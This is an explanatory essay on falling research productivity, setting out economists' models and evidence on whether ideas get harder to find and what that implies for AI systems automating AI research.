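# Do Ideas Get Harder to Find for AI Researchers, or Only for Human Ones?

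## What falling research productivity means and how it is measured

In many fields it takes more researchers each decade to keep progress going at the same pace. Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity that engineers call Moore's law. By the 2010s, keeping up that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start, as four economists found in a study of American research, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

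Economists often describe falling research productivity by saying that ideas are getting harder to find. One possible reason is depletion, meaning that researchers used up the best ideas first, about chips for example, and now have to search longer for the next one. Another is that researchers face human limits, because they must learn more before they can add anything, specialise in ever smaller areas, and join growing fields that have already hired the most able candidates. The difference between these explanations becomes much more important if AI systems take over the research, because they would also face depletion but might escape some of the human limits.

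### Growth as effort times productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by the research effort that produced it. If 1,000 researchers once kept chip density growing at 35% a year and the same growth later takes 18,000 researchers, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 18.

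Progress here means percentage growth, so going from one million transistors to two million counts as the same amount of progress as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The authors therefore define an idea as whatever raises the technology by a fixed percentage, and they concede that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. This definition suits the theory they wanted to test. In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, and in many later ones, research productivity is constant, so a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing exponentially forever, and hiring more of them permanently raises the growth rate.

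Research effort is hard to measure because the available records often show spending rather than the number of people who did the work. Bloom and colleagues divide that spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. A company that spends $10 million when graduates earn $50,000 counts as 200 researchers. If it spends $40 million once they earn $100,000, it counts as 400, even if much of the money went on machines. Without this division, rising wages alone would make research productivity appear to fall, because the same researchers would cost more.

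The wage correction also partly accounts for ability dilution, the fall in researchers' average ability as a growing field recruits beyond its most able candidates. Weaker recruits should earn less, so each of them adds less to measured effort. This works only as far as pay tracks research ability, and only if graduates stay comparable over time. The average graduate may have become less able as more Americans went to college. Graduate pay would then have risen more slowly than pay for a fixed level of ability, and using it would overstate the growth in research effort. In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) repeated the calculation with wage growth one percentage point a year higher. Research productivity still fell, but by 5.8% a year instead of 6.8% for chips, and by 4.1% instead of a little over 5% for the US economy.

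### What the economists found

The estimate for chips combines the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. Had research productivity stayed constant, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too. Instead, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The factor of 18 depends on whose spending is counted. It is 8 under the most conservative measure of the whole industry and 26 under the broadest. Intel's spending alone would give 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one young firm.

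An economy might keep adding new products, each with its own small group of researchers, so total research effort could rise even if the work on each product were as productive as ever. Studying single products avoids this problem. Crops are a good place to start because their yields and research budgets are fairly well documented. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, and the productivity of that research fell by 9.9% a year. The annual declines were 7.3% for soybeans, 6.1% for wheat and 3.4% for cotton. When Bloom and colleagues also count research on crop protection, such as pesticides, the declines are smaller, and cotton instead shows a rise of 1.3% a year, the one exception in their summary of results.

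Percentage growth makes less sense in medicine, because life expectancy tends to rise by a similar number of years each decade, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts newly approved drugs and years of life saved instead. Effort in drug research rose ninefold after 1970 while the yearly number of new drugs showed little trend, so research productivity fell by 3.5% a year. For cancer, the paper measures effort by the number of published clinical trials. Years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight per published trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. The productivity of cancer research had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, which shows that progress in a field can get easier before it gets harder.

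Company records give a rougher measure of research productivity but cover more of the economy. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress at listed American firms by growth in sales, market value, staff or sales per worker. Research productivity fell by an average of about 9% a year, with estimates ranging from 4.2% to 14.5% depending on the measure and on how many decades a firm could be followed. It rose at roughly one in eight of the firms followed over three decades. Sales can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to ideas, and the main sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank. Including those decades, with growth set at 1%, reduces the decline among firms followed for three decades from 11.1% to 10.3% a year.

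For the US economy as a whole, progress means growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or a little over 5% a year. Most of that fall comes from rising effort, while slower growth accounts for a factor of less than two. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. The economy-wide fall is also evidence against the more hopeful possibility that research productivity declines within each product line but entirely new products make up for it.

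Some economists doubt that these declines mean ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth without observing them. They linked patents to US Census Bureau records of firms from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of research had risen. In the late 1970s, when a firm raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6%; by the mid-2010s, they rose by about 4.8%. Growth in a firm's patents also continued to predict growth in its sales per worker. The growth that remained after accounting for patents fell, and Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas. Regulation and market structure can also affect how much growth an idea produces.

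Patents capture only some of the ideas that matter, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and a patent in 2015 may not represent the same percentage improvement as one in 1980. Their objection is strongest for the economy-wide and company figures, because much happens between an invention and a sale. It is weaker for chips, where researchers can measure progress by counting transistors.

### The idea production function

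A yearly rate of decline does not tell us how quickly a field gets harder, because it also depends on how fast the field is moving. To separate the two, economists use an idea production function, an equation that links progress to the level of technology and the effort spent on improving it:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the level of the technology, for instance the number of transistors on a chip. The term dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising at a given moment, and E is effective research effort. (A constant that sets the units would normally stand in front.) Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, and the roles of the two exponents are easier to see:

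growth rate of A = A^(−β) · E^λ

β is the difficulty exponent. It governs how quickly further progress gets harder as the technology improves. When β is 0, the level of technology drops out and a fixed team produces steady exponential growth, as in Romer's model. When β is 1, a fixed team adds the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage growth dwindles. In general, each doubling of A divides the growth that a given effort yields by 2^β.

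Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips that is about 7 divided by 35, or 0.2. For the US economy it is about 5 divided by 1.5, which is more than 3. Research productivity fell faster per year in chips than in the economy at large. Relative to progress, though, it fell more slowly in chips than in any other case for which they estimate β, because chips improved so much. Chip researchers achieved about 21 doublings in 43 years, and their research productivity fell by about 13% with each one. With a β of 3.4, a single doubling of the economy's total factor productivity would reduce research productivity by about 90%.

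λ is the parallel-effort exponent, which describes how strongly the pace of progress responds to more research effort at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.75, they make it only 68% faster, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1, partly because economists have not agreed on a value; some have even considered values above 1, since researchers can also help one another. When the authors try 0.75 instead, the yearly decline for chips comes out at 5.1% and for the economy at 4.1%.

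The ratio of the two exponents, λ/β, is the returns to research effort, or r. It is roughly the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If technology and effort both grow at steady rates, the growth rate in the second equation stays constant only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as E. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort, without knowing either exponent. This is useful because there is little agreement about λ.

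The estimates of β from Bloom and colleagues, who set λ at 1, imply these values of r:

| What improved | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β | r (1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Cotton yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
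| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |

The spread is wide, partly because of the choice of units. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip and doubling the corn grown per acre are not obviously equally large achievements.

### When the technology does the research

An r of 5 did not make chips improve faster and faster. Better chips helped engineers design the next ones, but people still did most of the work, and their number grew for reasons other than better chips. If AI systems carried out AI research, by contrast, better AI would mean more or better researchers, so research effort would grow as the technology improved.

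The usual measure of the technology in this case is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. If a new program matches an old one with half the computation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite OpenAI's finding that by 2017 the best image recognition programs needed one-eighteenth of the computation that equally good ones had needed in 2012, which means efficiency doubled about every 15 months. The measure misses a good deal of progress, such as ChatGPT being far better at conversation than the model OpenAI built it from. Eth and Davidson point out that such progress is hard to quantify.

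They use a toy model to show what happens when progress in a technology increases the number of researchers working on it. In the model, AI researchers run on a fixed stock of computers and work only on making AI software more efficient. Each time efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many researchers. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

Now suppose that each doubling requires three times as much work as the one before. Progress then slows even though the workforce keeps growing. The second doubling takes 18 months, because a workforce twice as large has three times as much work to do. The third takes 27 months, because four times the original workforce has nine times the original work to do.

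If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months, the third a little under 7 and the fourth about 5. So progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided that the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

The threshold between accelerating and slowing growth is r = 1. There, each doubling of the technology needs exactly twice the work of the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so every doubling takes 12 months. With λ at 1, the work per doubling grows by a factor of 2^β, so a factor of 3 corresponds to an r of about 0.63, a factor of 2 to an r of 1, and a factor of 1.5 to an r of about 1.7. The threshold is the same for any λ. If effort rises in proportion to the technology, A can replace E in the equation, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). This rises with A when λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, and falls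 when r is below 1.

Taken literally, the faster case would fit infinitely many doublings into 48 months. No real technology can do that, so r would have to drop at some point, and what matters is how far progress would get before then. The toy model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and the months needed to train a new system. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the things that could hold progress back. It cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, all from historical data.

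### Whose difficulty the numbers measure

For chips, crops and the economy, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by converting spending into a number of researchers. When progress per researcher falls, this measure doesn't show whether the remaining ideas have become harder to find or researchers have become less effective at finding them. Bloom and colleagues also mention other possible causes, such as firms spending more of their research budgets on defending their market position, or a decline in basic research hurting everyone who builds on it. They also cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors had become older when they first patented and worked in larger teams. Jones attributed this to the "burden of knowledge", the growing amount that a newcomer has to learn.

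Suppose, for example, that λ is 1, that depletion alone would give a β of 0.8, and that human researchers become less effective in proportion to A^(−0.4) as the technology advances, because they have more to learn. An economist who counts heads will unknowingly add the two effects together and report a β of 1.2. That makes r 0.83, which implies that a self-improving workforce of AI researchers would slow down. But if having more to learn didn't make the AI researchers less effective, their β would be 0.8 and their r would be 1.25, so they would speed up. The same head counts and growth rates would also fit a world in which depletion accounted for the whole 1.2, and there the AI researchers would slow down.

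## The view that the best ideas are used up first

Economists often compare the depletion of ideas to overfishing. Later boats on a lake catch less than the first ones, however skilled their crews, because fewer fish remain. If research works like this, AI researchers will be limited to the ideas that human researchers have not already found.

### Fishing out

*Is the rate of production of useful ideas really dependent on the number of people involved?* (benespen, 2018) quotes Paul Romer on the "fishing-out effect": "the more things you've discovered, the harder it is to find other ones." Romer credited the economist Charles Jones, who co-wrote "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", with arguing that something must offset the growing number of researchers. Romer also named another possible offset, that a field cannot absorb many newcomers quickly. This would lower the parallel-effort exponent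 λ but not change the difficulty exponent β.

Jones had started from a mismatch between the data and Romer's 1990 model, in which more researchers mean faster growth. Jones (1995) pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially while economic growth rates had stayed roughly level. In a companion article, *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), he modified Romer's model to fit the evidence.

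The modification changes how existing knowledge affects new research. In the idea production function, Jones raises the level of technology to a power φ, which equals 1 − β. Romer's model is the case where φ equals 1. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) describes two opposing effects on φ. Researchers "stand on the shoulders" of their predecessors, which raises φ, and they fish out the pool of ideas, which lowers it. If φ is negative, fishing out dominates, and a team of fixed size makes smaller absolute advances each year.

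Fishing out requires a negative φ, which is a stricter condition than falling research productivity. When φ is between 0 and 1, a fixed team makes larger absolute advances every year, but the percentage growth it produces still declines. The estimate for chips, a β of 0.2, corresponds to a φ of 0.8, so on balance earlier advances made later ones easier in absolute terms. For the US economy, a β of 3.4 corresponds to a φ of −2.4, which is fishing out on a large scale.

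Klüppel and Knott, in *Are ideas being fished out?*, tested the strict version on American firms and found the opposite, that firms' production of new knowledge rose with the stock of existing knowledge. The highest research productivity of any firm also rose over time. These results count against a negative φ, but not against one between 0 and 1. Research productivity still fell from year to year after they accounted for knowledge and research staff, and they conclude that fishing out does not explain the decline. However, all firms may be drawing on a shared pool that is running down, with firms that have more knowledge simply getting a larger share of what remains.

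The writer Holden Karnofsky makes a broader case for depletion in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, arguing that "ideas naturally get harder to find, because that's just how it is." He rejects the common reaction that scientific culture has deteriorated and needs repair. He compares innovators to miners, who bring up sooner what someone else would eventually have reached. He applies this argument to art as well as science, and doubts that a clone of Shakespeare would far surpass today's writers, because the original Shakespeare and his successors have already used so much of the material.

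Researchers evidently draw on a common stock of ideas, since different people often find the same one. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. At least once in their careers, 63% of them had been working on a problem when someone else published first, and 16% had experienced this more than once. The survey doesn't show whether the stock is shrinking, because two people may also reach the same idea at the same time when a recent discovery puts it within reach.

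Karnofsky expects stagnation by default, but he thinks advanced AI could cause an explosion of innovation by supplying enormous numbers of additional researchers. As the best ideas are used up, each new one takes more work to find, but a large enough workforce can do that work for a long time.

### Research as a series of random draws

The economist Samuel Kortum modeled the depletion of ideas mathematically in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). Over four decades, American research employment had grown sixfold while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant, and Kortum wanted one model that would produce all three trends. In his model, researchers sample at random from the possible ways of making a product, and breakthroughs "become increasingly hard to find" as the technology advances.

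The working-paper version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), treats each idea as a draw from a probability distribution of qualities. An idea counts as an invention only if it is better than every earlier idea for the same product. In the model, researchers never forget a technique, so the best quality found so far never falls. The distribution of untried techniques stays the same.

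Suppose researchers have made 99 independent draws from one distribution and are about to make the hundredth. Before anyone looks at the results, each of the 100 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the last has a 1 in 100 chance of setting a record. After 9,999 draws, the next has a 1 in 10,000 chance. In general, after n draws, the chance that the next sets a record is 1/(n+1).

This argument holds whatever the shape of the distribution and whoever makes the draw. A novice, a Nobel laureate and an AI system would all have the same chance if each drew at random from the same pool. The 1/(n+1) figure is an average over possible histories, as Jones explains. The odds are worse in a field that had extraordinary luck early on and better in one with a poor record so far.

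The same symmetry gives the likely wait for the next improvement. After n draws, the chance that the next m produce no record is n/(n+m), because the best of all n+m draws must then be among the first n. This chance is one half when m equals n, so researchers must double the total number of draws to have an even chance of at least one improvement. They need 99 more draws after the first 99, and 9,999 more after the first 9,999. On average, the first 100 draws yield about 5.2 records, and the next 9,900 yield only 4.6.

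If research grows at a steady percentage rate, the growing number of draws offsets these falling odds. With 5% growth a year, about one product in 20 improves each year, indefinitely. With a fixed number of researchers, the number of improvements per year would fall, and after 20 years it would be about half what it was after ten. AI researchers who made draws a thousand times faster would reach the next few records far sooner. But each new record would still require another doubling of the total number of draws, so a fixed workforce of AI researchers would slow down just as a human one does.

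### How much each improvement is worth

The odds of setting a record are the same for every distribution, but the size of the improvement depends on the upper tail, meaning how rare excellent ideas are compared with good ones.

If the quality of ideas has an exponential tail, the chance that a draw exceeds quality x is e^(−θx), where θ sets how quickly good ideas thin out. After n draws, the record is typically near ln(n)/θ, the level that one draw in n would exceed. Each doubling of the number of draws therefore adds the same amount, ln(2)/θ. With a power-law (Pareto) tail, the chance of exceeding x is x^(−a), so the record is typically near n^(1/a), and each doubling multiplies it by the same factor, 2^(1/a).

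The difference is small at first and then becomes enormous. Here the typical record after 100 draws equals 100 in each case, and the power law has an exponent of 2:

| Number of draws | Bell curve | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 111 | 115 | 141 |
| 400 | 121 | 130 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 160 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 204 | 300 | 10,000 |

Kortum proved that only a power-law tail makes the average record a constant percentage better than the one it replaces. He needed this property because productivity had grown at a steady percentage rate while patenting had stayed flat. With such a tail, if research effort goes into making draws and λ is 1, β equals the tail's exponent a. Doubling all the research ever done would then raise the level of technology by about 23% in the US economy, where β is 3.4, and multiply it by 32 in chips, where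 β is 0.2.

With an exponential tail, β is not constant. Going from 100 to 200 in the table takes 100 times as many draws, and going from 200 to 400 would take another 10,000 times as many. An economist who estimated β from the first doubling would badly underestimate the difficulty of the second. This is a reason to be cautious about projecting any historical estimate far into the future, including those for AI research, where faster progress could quickly bring a field to parts of the tail that nobody has observed.

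*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) leaves a similar question open for AI itself. It conservatively estimates that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, grows about tenfold a year. If each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, this growth produces only linear progress, as in the exponential column. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential. The paper treats both outcomes, and anything between them, as possible.

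Economists assume the power law partly because it fits steady growth, but Kortum's own calibration shows that it fits other facts only loosely. Statistical studies generally found that doubling the stock of past research raises productivity by less than about 7%, which implies a tail exponent above 10. With such an exponent, his model could explain the share of resources the economy devotes to research, but industrial research then accounted for only 10–20% of productivity growth. The economy's β of 3.4 is based on attributing all productivity growth to research.

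### Combining old ideas

Discoveries might add to the pool of possible ideas rather than deplete it. Romer observed in 1993 that a children's chemistry set allows more distinct mixtures than there are atoms in the universe. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman built a growth model, now known as recombinant growth, in which new ideas are combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. If researchers can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 recipes, and 20 allow more than a million. Each discovery that can serve as a new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes.

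A larger pool helps only if someone can find the good recipes in it. When Romer presented his calculations at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream." Weitzman concluded that growth would be limited by people's capacity to process a rapidly growing number of ideas. In his model, the number of combinations is so large that it never limits growth.

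In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) express the same problem as an equation. They assume that most combinations are useless and that researchers have already found many of the useful ones. In one version of their model, discoveries rise only with the logarithm of the number of combinations. A researcher who can draw on 20 pieces of knowledge has about a million combinations to choose from, and one who can draw on 40 has about a trillion but makes only twice as many discoveries. This version leads back to the standard idea production function. If discoveries rose with even a small fixed power of the number of combinations, growth would explode. The historical record shows no such explosion, so researchers have presumably been able to use only a tiny part of the growing pool.

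Jones combines recombination with Kortum's random draws. Each recipe in his model has a random quality, and research consists of adding ingredients and learning how good the resulting recipes are. If the qualities have an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, because each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and each doubling adds a fixed amount to the best quality. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does the best quality. Recombination can therefore sustain exponential growth without Kortum's power law.

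Growth in this model still requires more and more researchers. Jones assumes that φ is below 1 for ingredients too, so a constant number of researchers would add them at a falling percentage rate. Good recipes keep getting harder to find, and a growing population of researchers makes up for it. The result also still depends on the tail of the distribution of recipe quality. With a bell curve, the technology grows at half the rate of the number of ingredients. With a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, growth accelerates without limit. With the very thin tail of the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, progress is only linear.

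Jones also assumes that evaluating recipes takes very little effort. His researchers spend effort on each ingredient rather than each recipe, even though the forty-first ingredient adds more than a trillion new recipes. If every recipe needed its own test, a workforce whose tests grew exponentially could add ingredients only at a linear rate. Technology would then also grow linearly, as it does when Kortum's researchers draw from an exponential tail. Recombination overcomes depletion in Jones's model because researchers can somehow judge whole families of recipes at once.

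Patents offer some evidence on which version is closer to the truth. Kortum's large, percentage-sized improvements should arrive at a constant rate, while Jones's smaller ones should become steadily more frequent. Jones cites substantial increases in patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications. Kortum set out to explain a flat patent series, but it covered only domestic inventors, and he acknowledged that including foreign ones would give a clear upward trend. Fort and colleagues also found that patents per research dollar rose, whereas in Kortum's model they fall. Inventors may have changed what they choose to patent, so this evidence isn't decisive, but it favours a pool of ideas that grows over one that only empties.

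### Searching with predictions

Chemists use theory and experience to guess which molecules are promising, rather than testing them in random order, and a searcher with better guesses needs fewer tests. The 1/(n+1) rule does not apply to this kind of search, because the rule requires every draw to come from the same distribution.

A search for a new drug, for example, can involve billions of possible molecules, and each test costs money. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) model an innovator who uses a predictive model to estimate each candidate's probability of success. The innovator tests the most promising candidate first, works down the ranking, and stops at the first success or when the next candidate's chance of success is too low to justify the cost of testing it. The predictions can come from theory, intuition or AI. More accurate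 predictions make a discovery more likely and shorten the search.

Suppose that ten of 1,000 compounds work. Someone who tests them in random order needs 91 tests on average to find the first one that works. If an AI system picks out 100 compounds that include five of the ten, testing those in random order takes about 17 tests on average. The compounds are the same in both cases, so all of the improvement comes from the searcher.

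How much room there is for improvement of this kind depends on the field. Cunningham, in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft by the economist Tom Cunningham, compares possible designs to points on a landscape whose heights nobody knows until they visit. He distinguishes three types of landscape:

- On a random landscape every point is independent of the others. Intelligence is no use beyond keeping track of the points already visited, so AI helps only by testing faster. Cunningham's examples include discovering new species and reading the exact sequence of a genome.
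- On a rugged landscape nearby points resemble each other but distant ones are unrelated. The best prediction for a new point depends only on its neighbours, and a fairly simple rule is enough to make it.
- On a regular landscape a hidden structure connects distant points. Every past observation can then improve the prediction for an untried design, and greater intelligence can make a large difference. Cunningham puts protein folding and the search for candidate drugs here.

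Agrawal and colleagues use the word "rugged" differently. They apply it to biology, where they think theory and intuition poorly capture how designs are related, and that is where they expect AI to help most.

A field can move from one kind of landscape to another as knowledge grows. Cunningham counts plant breeding as random if breeders only keep the highest-yielding plants from the last crop. A breeder who could predict yield from a plant's genes would be searching a regular landscape instead. Newtonian mechanics made a similar change to bridge design by letting engineers calculate whether a bridge would stand before building it. So a decline in research productivity among people who search almost blindly is little evidence of what a searcher who recognised the structure would find.

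Guidance also causes a kind of depletion, however, because good predictions move the easy successes to the front. In the drug example, the random searcher finds the ten working compounds at an even pace, about one per 91 tests. The AI-guided searcher finds the first five at a rate of one per 17 tests. After the shortlist is exhausted, the other five are scattered among the remaining 900 compounds and take about 150 tests each. If the pool is fixed and predictions have stopped improving, we should expect a skilled searcher to make rapid progress early and then stall.

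The effect of AI guidance on long-run growth depends on whether the guidance keeps getting better. Suppose ideas have a power-law tail with an exponent of 1.5, and AI predictions make every test worth ten random draws. With the same number of tests, the technology ends up 4.6 times as advanced as it would have been without the predictions. But doubling it again still requires 2.8 times as many tests in total, as before. The predictions therefore produce a one-time jump in the pace of research and leave β at 1.5.

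If the value of a test instead rises with the square root of the technology, because every advance also improves the predictions, β falls from 1.5 to 1. With λ at 1, r then rises from 0.67 to 1, the threshold at which a self-improving workforce stops slowing down. Kortum mentioned that successful research might create general knowledge that improves the distribution from which everyone draws, but left this possibility for later work.

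Human theory and intuition have been improving for centuries, and the historical estimates of β already include the benefit. For AI researchers to face a lower β, their predictions would have to improve faster, relative to the technology, than human theory and intuition have, not just be better than people's predictions today.

AI researchers would also have to test their predictions. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains from better hypotheses may go unrealised without heavy investment in testing capacity. Laboratories can run many slow tests side by side, but they then pay for tests that an early success would have made unnecessary. If tests are fast, laboratories can run them one at a time and stop as soon as something works. Agrawal and colleagues therefore see promise in self-driving laboratories, where an AI system proposes a hypothesis, a robot tests it and the result improves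 the next proposal.

A searcher who could perfectly predict the quality of every design in a fixed pool would go straight to the best one, and no further progress would be possible. Some technologies also have a limit, as mathematicians have proved for some algorithms. More skilled researchers get close to that limit sooner, but they cannot pass it. If new discoveries keep enlarging the pool, progress may never end, and its pace depends on whether searchers learn to recognise good combinations of ideas as fast as the bad ones multiply.

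## The view that human learning is the limit

Even if good ideas were as plentiful as ever, human researchers might find them more slowly. Each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything, and there is more to learn each time. Albert Einstein lamented in 1932 that scientists had to confine themselves to ever smaller areas, because "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited." Benjamin Jones, an economist who has studied this burden of knowledge for two decades, quoted him in an April 2026 San Francisco Fed talk, *AI in Research & Development*. He is not the Charles Jones who modelled ideas as recipes.

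*As Science Evolves* (2011) argues that if a person has time to learn only a fixed number of papers, the share of the literature they know halves each time the literature doubles. Researchers can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower area, which means each of them can do less alone.

### How researchers choose their training

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009), Benjamin Jones built these two responses into a model of economic growth. He starts from the fact that a mathematician cannot leave her knowledge to her children the way she could leave them a factory or another kind of wealth.

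The model arranges all knowledge around a circle, with electronics on one stretch and biochemistry on another. Knowledge at each point has a depth, which is how much a future innovator must learn to reach the frontier there. Each future innovator chooses how wide a stretch of the circle to master, so the amount they must learn is breadth multiplied by depth. If the depth doubles, they can learn twice as much and cover the same stretch as before, or learn the same amount and cover half of it.

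Jones assumes that people who know more areas have more ideas because they have more to combine. Breadth also determines whether they can carry out an idea alone. Ted Hoff had the original idea for the microprocessor and developed the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who could do it. Jones assumes that forming such teams takes no resources, so in his model narrow innovators lose output only because they have fewer ideas. Real teams have to coordinate their work, which would make the loss larger.

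The model leads to the idea production function, but it splits the difficulty exponent β into two parts. In simplified notation:

β = d + m·s

Here d is the difficulty that comes from the ideas themselves, s is how fast innovators become narrower as technology advances, and m is how strongly their output depends on their breadth. The difficulty d rises with depletion and falls if earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

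Suppose s is 0.5, so that each doubling of the technology reduces an innovator's breadth by about 29%. If m is 0.8, each innovator's output then falls by about 24%, and the burden of knowledge adds 0.4 to β. If depletion alone gave a β of 0.8, the total would be 1.2, as in the earlier example. In a fuller version of the model, learning also takes time, so the burden slows growth further by shortening careers.

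### Six predictions about inventors

In this model, people study for longer as the economy grows, even if knowledge gets no deeper, because growth makes ideas more valuable and so more education pays off. Longer training alone is therefore weak evidence for the burden of knowledge. Longer training together with narrower expertise is much stronger evidence, because if people learn more and their expertise still covers a narrower range, knowledge must have become deeper.

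Jones tested the model on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. He used an inventor's age at first patent as a proxy for length of education, and the number of inventors on a patent as a proxy for teamwork. He measured specialisation by how often inventors who worked alone switched technological fields from one patent to the next. He excluded teams from this measure because a member can enter a new field by relying on colleagues. To estimate the depth of knowledge behind a patent, he counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on back to 1975.

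| Prediction | What Jones found |
|---|---|
| Education lengthens over time | Age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade |
| Inventors specialise more over time, if knowledge deepens fast enough | The probability of switching fields fell by about 6% per decade |
| Teams grow over time, under the same condition | The average team grew from 1.70 inventors to 2.25 |
| Inventors specialise more where knowledge is deeper | Inventors with more patents in the citation tree switched fields less often |
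| Teams are larger where knowledge is deeper | Teams grew with the size of the citation tree, and faster for the largest trees |
| Education is equally long in every field | Average age at first patent was about 29 in 30 of 36 fields |

The last prediction is the most surprising, since inventing a drug might seem to require more schooling than inventing a toy. In the model, people move into the fields that pay best until incomes are equal, and how much education is worth buying depends on income. People who enter a deep field therefore specialize more narrowly instead of studying longer. As predicted, inventors of drugs and amusement devices started at similar ages, but drug patents had 2.90 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

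This result is less impressive than it looks, because Jones limited the age data to people who first appeared in the patent records between 25 and 35. Averages within such a narrow window cannot differ much. He found similar results with other windows, but those were narrow too. The birth dates also came from a public website that covered only some inventors, nearly all of whom had at least one patent not assigned to an employer. On the fourth prediction, Jones acknowledges that the citation trees mostly reflect recent work, so inventors with large trees may have stayed in their field because it was going well.

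The trends over time are better supported. Teams grew in all 36 technological fields, and switching became rarer in 34 of them. Other researchers had already found that academics in physics, biology, chemistry, mathematics, psychology and economics were coauthoring more of their papers.

Jones also links larger teams to a fall of about half in patents per American research worker after 1975. If inventors work in larger teams but take as long as ever between patents, the same number of people will produce fewer patents. But the growth in team size that he found would account for a fall of only about a quarter. Fort and colleagues found that patents per research dollar rose, which also makes it less clear how large a decline there is to explain.

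### Later starts to great careers

If newcomers have more to learn, great discoveries should come later in life. Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, gathered records of 547 Nobel Prize winners and 286 inventors from almanacs of technology. Over the twentieth century, the average age at which they did their most important work rose by about six years, or about eight after allowing for their fields and countries of birth.

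Part of the increase came from populations growing older, which has nothing to do with learning. More 50-year-olds were around to make discoveries. Using US census data, Jones estimated that this accounted for about 40% of the eight-year trend. The rest came from a later start. Great innovators typically became active in research at age 23 in 1900 and at 31 in 2000, and they did not make up for the delay by producing more after middle age. Nobel winners' age at their highest degree rose by only about four years, so longer formal education can explain roughly half of the delay.

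The world wars provide a test of whether researchers could have skipped some of this training. Future Nobel winners who were between their undergraduate and graduate degrees when war broke out finished their doctorates about two years later than others. Those interrupted by the Second World War also did their prizewinning work two to three years later, although the First World War had little such effect. After losing years of study, these scientists went back and finished their training rather than starting research with less of it.

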